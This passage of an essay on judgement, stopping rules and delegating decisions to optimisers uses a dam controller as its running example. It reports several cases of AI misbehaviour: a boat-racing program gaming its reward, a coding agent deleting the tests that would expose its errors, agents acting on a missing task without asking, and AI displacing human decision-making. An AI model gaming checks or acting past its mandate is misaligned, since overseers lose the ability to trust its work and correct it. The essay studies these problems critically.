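So they should wait, even though the project already looks profitable. An analyst doing a conventional cost-benefit analysis would miss this if they replaced the uncertain result with its average and approved any project with a value above zero. Fisher (1997) admits having done such analyses in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

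Fisher gives the general reason. Let a be the uncertain value of developing the land and b the value of preserving it. Someone who will learn both values before choosing can expect E[max(a, b)], the average of whichever turns out better. Without that information, they can expect only max(E[a], E[b]), the better of the two averages. The first is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the value of the information, which economists call quasi-option value.

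Fisher also claimed that this was the same as the value of being able to postpone an investment, as the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined it. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, shows that the two differ. In the valley example, waiting without learning would be worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and learning adds another 4.5. But the delay itself loses 0.5, so the owners gain only 4 by waiting rather than building now, and that is the figure they need when deciding whether to wait.

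Waiting has this extra value only under certain conditions, which the OECD lists as uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more. Fisher adds that the owners must be free to postpone the project. If they would learn nothing from the year of measurements, they should build now and take 5. If they could drain the valley again at no cost, they could build now and reverse the decision if it went badly.

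Water released through the gates can't be put back, which is a reason to wait for a better forecast. But waiting may be irreversible too, because if the storm comes in the meantime, the controller loses the chance to make room for it. Somebody has to compare the two losses before the model can be used to justify caution.

### Choosing the program instead of the act

Calculating whether to think for longer also takes time. In the worked example, ten more minutes of search had a net value of 6 − 5 = 1. If the controller takes two minutes to calculate this, at a loss of 0.5 a minute, the delay cancels the whole gain. This is the first step of the regress that Simon and Selten noticed. Aristotle had described a version of it when he warned that people who were always deliberating would go on to infinity.

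Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, answer the regress by changing what the designer optimises. Good's standard looks for the best sequence of thoughts before each decision, and finding that sequence may be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian look instead for the best program that a given machine can run:

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over every program in L_M.

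- M is the machine, with its actual speed and memory.
- L_M is the set of all programs that M can run.
- E is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in those environments, including whatever happens while it is still computing.
- l_opt is the program with the highest value, and an agent that runs it is bounded-optimal.

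Such an agent doesn't need to reason about its own reasoning. If the best available program for the dam is "search for ten minutes, then use the best schedule found", the controller just runs it. The definition can also be met in practice. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many chess programs, so at least one of them must get the best results under tournament rules. A perfectly rational player, by contrast, would make the best move at once, which no computer can do, and a program that eventually finds the best move might take 10^50 times too long and lose on time.

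The best program depends on the kind of deadline. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and lead to actions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is exactly 7 seconds away, the program should run only the slowest. Suppose instead that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and that a signal will announce it. The slowest procedure then has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is better. There is a 50 per cent chance that only the first has finished when the signal comes and a 30 per cent chance that both have, so the plan is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. An operator who doesn't know when the storm will break should likewise make a rough plan first and improve it afterwards.

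Leaving the choice of program to a designer may only move the regress, since the designer has to find the best program and decide when to stop looking for it. Russell and Subramanian prove how to find it for simple cases such as sorting mail, but say that they can't yet identify the best chess program. Moving the regress still helps a great deal, because the designer can search before any decision is urgent, and one good program may serve for thousands of decisions. The search also doesn't have to be deliberate. Natural selection or training could produce a program that stops at about the right time without anyone knowing why.

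### Buridan's principle

Even a well-designed program can't guarantee a decision by nine o'clock. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, proves this with the old puzzle of a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, argues as follows:

1. Place the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let the donkey start at some point x between them.
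2. Let A_t(x) be its position after time t. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1.
3. The donkey is a physical system, so A_t(x) is a continuous function of x. In other words, for a fixed t, a small enough change in where it starts makes only a small difference to where it ends up.
4. A continuous function that goes from 0 to 1 must pass through every value in between.
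5. So for any t, however long, there is a range of starting points from which the donkey is still between the bales.

The principle covers any choice between separate options that depends on a continuous quantity. At a railway crossing, a driver who arrives long before the train will cross, and one who arrives after the train has reached the crossing will wait. Some arrival times in between leave the car on the track when the train comes.

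People usually suggest a rule such as "if in doubt, stop". Lamport replies that the driver then has to decide whether they are in doubt, which also depends on continuous inputs. Random jolts don't help either, because although they make it practically impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, a jolt is as likely to tip a ball towards the balancing point as away from it. Removing the deadline does help. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop in front of it and take as long as necessary to choose a side.

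The principle applies even to a digital controller, which compares discrete numbers, because a circuit must first turn the height of the river into a number. If 0 volts means no and 5 volts means yes, the circuit may still be at 2.5 volts when the computer reads it, and some parts of the machine may read this as yes and others as no. For years engineers didn't believe this could happen. They now give the circuit a little extra time to settle. The probability that it still hasn't settled falls exponentially with time, so the risk soon becomes smaller than that of other faults.

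The proof assumes that physics is continuous. Lamport defends this assumption but admits that its status is less clear in quantum mechanics. If the assumption holds, it applies to brains as much as to computers, so the principle doesn't show that people have a kind of judgement that machines lack. The principle also matters most when either option would be acceptable, which is when judgement about which to choose matters least. For example, a careful driver hesitates only when crossing and waiting would both be acceptable, and the danger comes from failing to do either.

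### Whether language models know when to stop

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so they face the problem of when to stop with every question. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming questions. They cut each model's reasoning off at many points and made it answer from what it had written so far. On average, 64.3 per cent of the reasoning came after accuracy had first reached its peak, and by the end accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below that peak.

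Most of the extra reasoning was wasted rather than harmful. On one set of mathematics problems, 78.8 per cent of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked, but accuracy then fell by only 1.83 points. On difficult science questions, it fell by 16.98 points.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because Guan and colleagues found each peak by looking back over the results. They estimated accuracy at each point from 16 answers, so some peaks must have been luck. A model also couldn't have found the peak this way, because it doesn't have the correct answers while it is reasoning. Guan and colleagues then compared the best results that three kinds of stopping rule could achieve. A rule that decides during the reasoning can do at least as well as one that sets a budget beforehand, which can do at least as well as one that chooses only between full reasoning and none, because the more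 flexible rules can copy the others. The published methods they tested fell short of the best possible versions.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, studied models that reach a correct answer and then abandon it. They tested five models on questions about images, forcing an answer after each step of reasoning. Stopping at the first correct answer would have improved accuracy by nearly 10 per cent on average. Lucky guessing seems unlikely to explain this, because guessing should be easier on multiple-choice questions, yet the models lost a correct answer on only about 11 per cent of those, compared with 24 per cent of questions without listed options.

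Making the models stop earlier saved a lot of reasoning but did not solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 cases in which a model had lost a correct answer and found that most errors were in logic or in reading the image, and few were in arithmetic. *ThinkBrake* (2025), an earlier test of one small model, found that ideal stopping would have cut the model's errors in mathematics to 6 per cent and used 54 per cent less reasoning. Better timing could therefore bring large gains, but a model can achieve them only if something in its own reasoning shows that it has done enough.

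### When to ask

An agent can also stop to ask a question. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes over the course of a task. They removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and gave it back after the agent had done 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected work. Their model of what should happen is

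VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where VOI(t) is the value of the information at time t and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If the dam's controller has made 60 per cent of its moves on the assumption that it should maximise revenue, learning that the owners wanted flood protection can be worth at most 40 per cent of what it was worth at the start.

The results depended on what information was missing. In one set of tasks, agents with full instructions succeeded at least once in three attempts 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for agents that never learned the goal. Agents that learned the goal after 10 per cent of the work succeeded 78 per cent of the time. This fell to 50 per cent for those that learned it after 30 per cent of the work, and to 39 per cent after 70 per cent, no better than never learning it. Information about which data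 to use became less useful more gradually, since agents could find out some of it for themselves. But agents that received it 90 per cent of the way through succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for those that never received it. Some of these groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide when to ask questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the goal is missing, a model needs to ask much earlier than halfway through.

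A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often failed to ask in a cruder test. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a row of x's and let models either act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 81.3 per cent of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7 per cent in a science simulation and 94.6 per cent in an online shop. The context sometimes suggested what to do next, which makes acting more understandable. But some of the models' responses acknowledged that the task was missing and carried on anyway.

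*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews similar findings, including a test in which agents tended to invent missing details rather than ask for them. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models prompted to ask more either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to be useful. They therefore trained a model with one reward for choosing when to ask and another for asking something helpful. It seems that optimisation can at least be aimed at asking at the right time, though the training depended on labels that marked which requests were unclear.

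### How much time has passed

A language model has no internal clock. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked models how many seconds a task would take them and then timed them. GPT-5's estimates were typically about six times too long, as though they were for a person doing the work. In 11 comparisons where the task labelled harder was actually quicker, GPT-5 correctly picked which task would take longer only twice. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) was more encouraging. It found that models associate longer text with more elapsed time and give shorter answers, without losing quality, to users who say they are in a hurry.

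Recent agents can check a clock, and some use it well. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told three agents to work on 222 tasks for a set time, usually between about a minute and several hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. When Fable had 75 seconds for one difficult question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the clock and answered after fifteen.

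However, an agent can keep to a schedule without judging time well. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then sat idle until the time was up. Asking for roughly sixteen times as much working time improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, whatever the instruction, and many users would prefer that on a closed question. On other tasks, stopping early lowered scores. Fable scored 36 per cent on one computer task when it had 15 minutes and 100 per cent when it had an hour.

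The agents also depended heavily on clocks and timestamps. When Sol estimated how long a finished run had taken, it was typically within 7 per cent, but without any time cues in the record it was typically wrong by a factor of more than five. A dam's owners can easily fix this by giving the controller a clock, but the controller would still have to judge how much another minute of thinking is worth.

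### What the calculations take as given

In the worked example, raising the penalty for delay from 0.5 to 1 a minute changed the right decision from thinking to acting. The owners might arrive at 0.5 by counting lost sales of electricity, while the villagers, who need time to leave their houses, would set a far higher penalty for a late flood warning. Russell and Subramanian treat utility as given from outside the agent, and deadlines as mostly a feature of that utility. The penalty for delay is part of the ranking of outcomes, so it can't be worked out from data about the river.

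The calculations also require a choice about how far ahead to count. Waiting a year before flooding the side valley was worth 9, and flooding it at once was worth 5. But a manager who will leave in six months, and who counts only what happens before then, gets nothing from waiting. If the company credits the manager with the project's expected value as soon as it begins, flooding the valley now has the higher value by the same arithmetic.

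Above all, the agent in these models already knows that it has a decision to make. Russell and Subramanian's program receives a signal when its deadline arrives. They mention the case in which no signal comes and the agent is "walking blindfolded towards the utility cliff", but they don't analyse it. Many decisions at a dam begin without a signal. A controller who hears a new sound from the turbine hall has to recognise, without any prompt from the evening's schedule, that it is a reason to drop the schedule and reconsider.

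A defender of bounded optimality can say that the definition covers this case too. If the set of environments includes nights when a turbine fails without warning, the best program will monitor for signs of failure, and training might find that program. This is a good reply for failures that resemble something in the set. But somebody has to judge which surprises to include before the search for a program begins, and they may leave out a kind of failure that later occurs.

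## Consequences, responsibility and what can be delegated

Leaving something out of an objective usually does more harm when the optimiser is better. At a hydroelectric dam, an operator who shifts some of the flow towards the evening peak in electricity demand may hardly disturb the fish downstream, but a controller that finds the most profitable of a thousand schedules may leave the river bed dry every afternoon. So it matters who writes the objective, whether they had the right to, and who is responsible for the results.

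### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that tries to publish as many papers as possible. Its research may improve at first, but it soon floods journals with variations of the same paper.

Part of the law follows from statistics alone. Suppose each schedule has a true value V, which covers everything that people in the valley care about, but the controller sees only a score, S = V + E, where E is an error that has nothing to do with V. Both are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. The controller picks a schedule that scores 4. Since V and E vary in the same way and contribute equally to the sum, each has an expected value of 2. The schedule is therefore, on average, only half as good as it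 looks. The general formula is

E[V | S] = S × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²),

where σ_V² and σ_E² are the variances of the value and the error. If the error had three times the variance of the value, a score of 4 would mean an expected value of only 1.

Searching harder increases the expected shortfall between a schedule's score and its true value. If both variances are 1, about one schedule in 430 scores 4 or more, so finding one takes nearly 9 bits of optimisation power. About one in 90,000 scores 6 or more. The expected true value is 2 for a schedule that scores exactly 4 and 3 for one that scores exactly 6, so the expected shortfall grows from 2 to 3. In this simplest case, the extra search does no harm and is still worth making, because the expected true value also rises.

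Optimisation without judgement does damage when raising the score uses up something valuable. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its points. It went round in circles, hitting obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race.

### When everything draws on the same water

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens to whatever an objective leaves out. Their model makes these assumptions:

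- People care about L attributes of the world and want more of each.
- The attributes compete for resources. A cost function rises with every attribute, and only states below a certain cost are possible.
- Each attribute has a lower limit.
- The objective includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those.
- The optimiser keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

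If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its lower limit. To see why, suppose the controller's objective is revenue and the fish still have more water than the minimum. The controller could earn slightly more by taking a little of that water, so it hasn't yet reached the best state for revenue.

We can adapt Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's numerical example to the dam. Let revenue, farm water, fish and the village's safety each have a value of at least zero, and suppose the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. A controller that maximises revenue alone reaches 10 for revenue and 0 for everything else, a total of 10. If the owners add farm water to the objective, revenue and farm water reach about 7.1 each, and the total is 14.1. In the original example, a system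 recommends content and the four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Whichever two of these the objective included, people eventually ended up worse off than at the start.

They also prove that people can end up as badly off as you like, under two further conditions. Moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth objects that the limit may not be low enough for the damage to outweigh the gain. In one example, someone starts with 2 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, maximises happiness alone, and ends with about 4.25 and 0, which is a slightly better total. Neth also objects that the first condition rules out any measure of value that has a lowest point, although a bad objective can do harm even if there is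 a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth suggests a more plausible condition, which is that some attribute the objective omits is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimising the objective must then leave people worse off. The village seems to meet this condition, since its houses are dry now and no amount of revenue would make up for flooding them as often as the river allows.

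These results describe where optimisation ends up, but not how soon it gets there. The assumption that everything competes is also too strong for a real dam. The objective doesn't include the soundness of the dam wall, but a controller that plans far enough ahead will protect it, because a broken dam earns nothing. The fish are in more danger because they need water when releasing it is less profitable, and they bring in no money.

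Adding to an objective can do harm too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward can go badly wrong if it gives even slight credit to a means. Suppose a big release earns 100 and the reservoir then takes 30 days to refill. To encourage the controller to store water, an engineer adds a reward of 5 for each day the reservoir is full. Releasing the water whenever the reservoir is full now earns between 3 and 4 a day on average, but never releasing it earns 5. A strong optimiser will therefore never release the water, though a weak one might never find this strategy.

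### Competence: could an optimiser choose well?

The regress of objectives showed only that some objective has to come from outside, and a single vague sentence might be enough. There are three possible reasons for people to keep more of the choice than that:

- Competence: no optimiser could make the prior choices well.
- Authority: an optimiser might choose well but would have no right to choose.
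- Answerability: an optimiser could not answer for the results.

The best argument about competence comes from economists. In standard decision theory, a person picks the action x with the highest expected payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the state of the world, such as storm or no storm. With better predictions, they know more about θ. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) ask how anyone comes to know u. They call the process of finding out "judgment", a narrower sense of the word than philosophers use.

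Their example is a bank that has to approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank is unsure whether the payment is fraudulent, it needs to know both the chance of fraud and how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. At the dam, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood, and an early release would prevent it but lose £20,000 in revenue. The release is worthwhile if the flood would do more than £200,000 of harm. A better weather forecast may change the 10 per cent, but the owners can't use it to work out how bad it is for a family to lose its home.

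This shows that predicting the weather leaves part of the decision undone, but not that only a person can do that part. Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume only a person can. A machine might predict fairly well what the villagers would say about losing their homes.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) divides judgement into two kinds. Opportunity judgement is the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve something, and payoff judgement is the ability to know which action to take in a given state. A turbine operator uses opportunity judgement to notice a strange sound and payoff judgement to know whether a cracked blade is a reason to shut the turbine down.

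In the simplest version of their model, a worker has a probability γ of spotting an improvement in each round, each improvement has a net value of M, and the work ends the first time the worker finds nothing to improve. The value of the whole process is therefore

V = γ(M + V), which gives V = γM/(1 − γ).

For a worker with a γ of 0.5, V equals M, and for a worker with a γ of 0.8, V equals 4M. A tool that doubles M also doubles the gap between the two workers, so better tools make noticing things more valuable.

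In the model, full automation fixes a system's judgement in advance, which makes the system less likely to notice opportunities. If the system is three-quarters as likely to notice them as the better worker, γ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and V from 4M to 1.5M, a loss of more than 60 per cent of the value. Automation can still be the better choice if it is cheap or reliable enough. But the disadvantage is an assumption of the model, which excludes automated systems that judge better than the people they replace. Agrawal and colleagues themselves say that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgement.

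The main objection to the competence claim is that people often choose badly. An engineer who copies the objective "revenue" from an old contract hasn't weighed the fish against anything, and a language model asked to review the objective would probably mention them. So competence is a comparison between people and particular machines, and the result could change with every new model. But developers also trained the reviewing model to score well on something, so its review may miss whatever that score left out.

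### Authority: who may choose?

A controller might have no right to set the flood risk, even if it set it as wisely as anyone could. The objective determines who gets the water and who bears the danger. Reasonable people disagree about such things, and Gabriel and Ghazavi argue that evidence and reasoning are unlikely to persuade everyone of a single moral theory. Unless those affected agree on principles together, some people will impose their values on others. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) formalises this idea by treating an AI system as a social choice function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one decision. It proposes judging such rules by the axioms that theorists already use for voting.

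But people can delegate their authority. Villagers already let an elected council set speed limits, and they could vote to let a controller set the acceptable flood risk for five years. If they understood what they were delegating and could take it back, this would be hard to object to. The claim about authority then requires only that the people affected consent and can later withdraw their consent.

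People who keep a vote may still lose control of the decision, though. Duke CE's *AI excels at complicated decisions but complex ones demand human judgment*, an article from a business-education company, draws on a study by the research organisation RAND to divide a decision into structuring, which means defining the problem and the options, and choosing, which means selecting one of them. If the dam's controller reduces 1,024 schedules to three that all dry out the river, the council can vote freely among them but cannot save the fish.

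*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes decisions in terms of decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle the outcome. In their model, AI can reduce people's power by taking their places, gaining decision-making power of its own, or controlling which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to the smallest ones.

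If five people decide by majority, any three of them can settle the matter, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems replace two of the five people, the two systems can't win a vote on their own, but nine of the ten groups include at least one of them.

In the model, this process ends with a single smallest coalition deciding everything. That would be a loss of collective control even if the coalition were one human dictator, so the danger isn't specific to AI. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives reasons people might not recover from such a loss. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations. A low rate would be a useful but ambiguous sign, because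 people also rarely override good advice.

Nobody can read 1,024 schedules, and human officials have always chosen which options to put before a council, so a shortlist is not sinister in itself. It matters more whether the councillors can find out what the controller left out and ask for another option.

### Answerability: who answers for the results?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

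1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns may come to behave in ways that its makers and operators could neither foresee nor control.
3. The machine can't be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Suppose the controller learns from experience that brief, violent releases of water earn more, and one of them sweeps away an angler. The engineers didn't program this, the operators had never seen it happen, and punishing a program achieves nothing. If this leaves a real gap in responsibility, that is a reason to keep such choices with somebody who can answer for them. Smith's idea that judgement requires having something at stake is more convincing as a point about responsibility than as a theory of what machines lack.

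Critics usually object to the first premise. The company knew the controller would keep learning and chose to connect it to the gates anyway. We hold people responsible for letting a dangerous animal loose even if they couldn't have predicted whom it would bite. The law can also require the company to pay for any harm, whether or not anyone was at fault.

This settles who pays, but the angler's family may also want somebody to explain the decision and accept blame for it. The directors can explain why they installed the controller, but perhaps not why it opened the gate that evening. Gabriel and Ghazavi report that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders reject the third premise, arguing that a machine can count as a moral agent, and could be made accountable, if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its own state and adapts its rules. Engineers could correct or remove such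 a machine, but they can do the same with a faulty valve, which nobody blames, so this kind of accountability seems to leave out what the family may want.

The gap may suit some of the people who create it. Duke CE observes that a leader's big mistake is a problem for that leader's career, while a mistake by an algorithm is a problem with the vendor. Requiring a manager's signature would identify who approved each release, but if the manager has ten seconds to approve a schedule that nobody can check, the signature mainly provides someone to blame. To make the manager truly answerable, the company would have to give them enough time and information to refuse a schedule.

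### Learning the objective from people

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who did much of the work on bounded optimality, has proposed a different way to deal with incomplete objectives. In what he calls an assistance game, the machine's goal is to satisfy people's preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do and say. Gabriel and Ghazavi explain that this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to consult people and to let them switch it off.

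For example, suppose the controller thinks a release has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20, perhaps because it would harm fish they care about. Releasing without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. An operator who knows what people want would approve the good release and stop the bad one, so asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

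The advantage of asking depends on how good the operator's judgement is and how uncertain the controller is. If the operator gives the wrong answer a third of the time, asking is worth only 4, the same as not asking. If the controller becomes 99 per cent sure that the release is good, asking adds only 0.2, and a small penalty for delay would make it go ahead alone. A controller that is confident for bad reasons will therefore stop asking when it most needs the operator's judgement.

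This is a good reply to the competence claim, because the owners no longer have to list everything that matters. But they still have to decide whose preferences count. Suppose a riskier schedule would save each of 10,000 electricity customers £2 a year but expose 100 villagers to a risk that each would pay £150 a year to avoid. Adding up the money favours the riskier schedule, by £20,000 to £15,000, and so would a majority vote. A rule that lets people refuse a serious danger to their homes favours the villagers. Even with perfect information about these preferences, the controller could still have no basis for choosing between the rules.

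Preferences can also be misinformed or unethical. Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people what self-driving cars should do in emergencies. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people with higher status. A machine that learned this preference accurately would act unjustly as a result. Somebody has to decide in advance whether the machine should follow people's current preferences or the ones they would have after reflection.

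The owners must also decide how people can correct the controller, and how often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep an incomplete objective safe by revising it at intervals so that it always includes the attributes they currently care about most. This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If one night without water kills the fish, a weekly review is too infrequent.

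Neth points out that people also need to know which attributes matter most at each stage, but they were using a simplified objective because they couldn't measure everything. A simpler policy is to stop whenever things start getting worse, but that may be hard to recognise. If this year's releases destroy the eggs of fish that would have returned in four years, the river will look healthy until then. When the fish fail to return, people might not be able to tell whether the releases or a warm sea was the cause. How long the controller spends learning what people want therefore affects what it can learn. If it treats one year without complaints as approval, it may wrongly learn that nobody objects to the releases.

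### A layer that governs optimisation

In the June 2026 paper *Architectural Wisdom*, Stanford computer scientist Edward Chang defines intelligence as optimising a given objective and wisdom as governing whether and how a system may optimise it. He proposes giving these prior choices to a separate layer above the optimiser. Before the system acts, that layer would have to settle how far ahead consequences count, whom they count for, and which losses nobody could undo.

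At the dam, it would work something like this:

1. The owners enter "maximise revenue". The layer changes the objective to cover several years, to include the farms and the village, and to mark the loss of the fish as irreversible.
2. It checks each proposed plan for such things as deception, harm to people whom the objective excludes, and a lack of proper authorisation.
3. If the checks conflict, it can refuse the plan, take a reversible holding action or refer the matter to people.
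4. People can revise its limits through an agreed procedure, though some limits are protected against later changes.

Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would take account of long-term effects and angry neighbours anyway, since both can get in the way of almost any goal. Chang's reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, which covers intelligence only as skill at reaching given goals, so it can't show that wisdom lies outside intelligence in a broader sense.

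One of Chang's own examples also fits the objection fairly well. A coding agent told to clean up a codebase deletes the tests that would have revealed errors. Chang blames the lack of a governing layer, but anyone who asks for such a clean-up presumably wants the software to keep working. An agent that interpreted the request better would have left the tests alone.

The governing layer is itself an optimiser, because optimisation needs only an ordering and the layer has one. It ranks plans that pass the checks above plans that fail, and Chang allows it to rank the remaining plans afterwards. Chang resists combining the layer's six measures into one score too early, because a gain on one could then hide a loss on another. But if no plan passes, the layer may choose a "least-violating" holding action, which can bring back the trade-off that the separate measures were meant to prevent. Suppose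 a storm arrives during a drought, and the layer has to choose between certainly ruining the harvest and a 2 per cent chance of flooding the village. It must compare the two harms to decide which option violates its limits less.

When the layer decides a case alone, it is an optimiser whose objective consists of its limits and its list of affected parties. That isn't a defect, and a second optimiser with a different objective could catch many of the first one's mistakes. But the layer can have omissions too. If nobody listed the anglers, it will approve plans that endanger them. When it refers a case to people, it stops optimising and relies on their judgement, which may be its most useful feature.

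Chang leaves the formulas for the six measures, and any tests, to later work. Chang compares the protected limits to the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast, which he asked for because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. But suppose the villagers vote, after ten dry years, to accept a higher risk of flooding in return for cheaper electricity. They may have thought about it carefully, or the company may have persuaded them with a misleading campaign. The layer is supposed to accept the change in the first case and resist it in the second, so somebody has to decide which case it is.

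## Human patients who solve problems well and decide badly

Some people with damage to the front of the brain do well on intelligence tests but can no longer hold a job, look after their money or get through a shopping list. Writers often cite them to distinguish judgement from intelligence. The most famous of these patients wanted fairly ordinary things and kept failing to get them, so they differ from Aristotle's clever villain, who lacks practical wisdom because his aims are bad.

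### Patient EVR

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described this patient, whom they called EVR. He was a successful accountant of 35 when doctors found a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. Surgeons removed it, but the operation damaged the underside and the lower inner surface of both lobes. According to Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, EVR returned to work after three months, then left to go into a building business with a former colleague whom their employer had fired, and lost all his savings. Several later employers dismissed him for being late and disorganised. His wife left him, and a second marriage also ended in divorce.

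Trivial choices took up much of his time. He sometimes spent a whole day shaving and washing his hair. Before buying something small, he spent a long time comparing brands, prices and ways to buy it. He refused to throw away dead houseplants or his five broken television sets.

Two years after the operation, EVR had a verbal IQ of 120, a performance IQ of 108 and a memory score of 140, on scales where 100 is average. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out by trial and error whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and notice when the rule changes. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional and recommended psychotherapy.

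EVR could give good advice. Examiners told him about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient after learning that the patient had been forced into cannibalism to survive. He answered that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient, not to judge him. Eslinger and Damasio concluded that EVR still knew how people normally behave and could recall it when questioned, but that real situations did not bring it to mind. So he could judge a difficult case well if someone else noticed it and described it to him.

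Schneider and Koenigs (2017) cite four other reports of behaviour like EVR's after damage to the same region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. *The Cognitive and Behavioral Effects of Meningioma Lesions Involving the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared patients who had tumours of EVR's type in this region with patients whose tumours were elsewhere. After surgery, the two groups did equally well on tests of intellect, memory, language and perception. But the first group coped less well with everyday life and did worse on a gambling test in which the packs of cards that pay most at first lose money in the end. This comparison is better evidence than a single case because both groups had had a brain tumour and an operation.

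### Errands without a signal

Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess designed two tests to reveal such failures. In the Six Elements Test, a patient has 15 minutes to divide among six simple tasks. They can switch tasks at any time but must follow a few rules about the order of the tasks and the time spent on each. In the Multiple Errands Test, the patient takes a list to a shopping street and has to buy things such as a brown loaf, find out certain facts and be in a particular place at a set time, while spending as little as possible.

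Each errand is easy, but the patient has to organise them all and gets no cue when it is time to switch. In most intelligence tests, by contrast, the examiner presents one problem at a time and each has a correct answer. Shallice and Cipolotti, in *Prefrontal cortex and neurological impairments of active thought*, make a similar distinction between well-structured problems such as chess, which specify the start, the goal and the result of every move, and less well-structured ones such as cooking for guests.

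Shallice and Burgess (1991), in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, gave two open-ended tests to three people with head injuries. All three had scored well on tests of intelligence, language and perception, and two had also done well on other tests of frontal lobe function. But all three had severe difficulty with the open-ended tests, typically because they spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as causes. They argued that the patients had formed the intention to switch tasks but couldn't revive it unless something in front of them prompted it.

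An experiment that Shallice and Cipolotti describe supports this explanation. In it, 45 patients had to press a key every 30 seconds while working on something else, with a stopwatch to help them. The eight with damage at the very front of the brain pressed it every 48 seconds on average, and the others every 32. The eight had no trouble with control tasks that didn't involve time. A dam operator with this kind of damage might calculate a release schedule correctly but still be refining it when the storm arrives.

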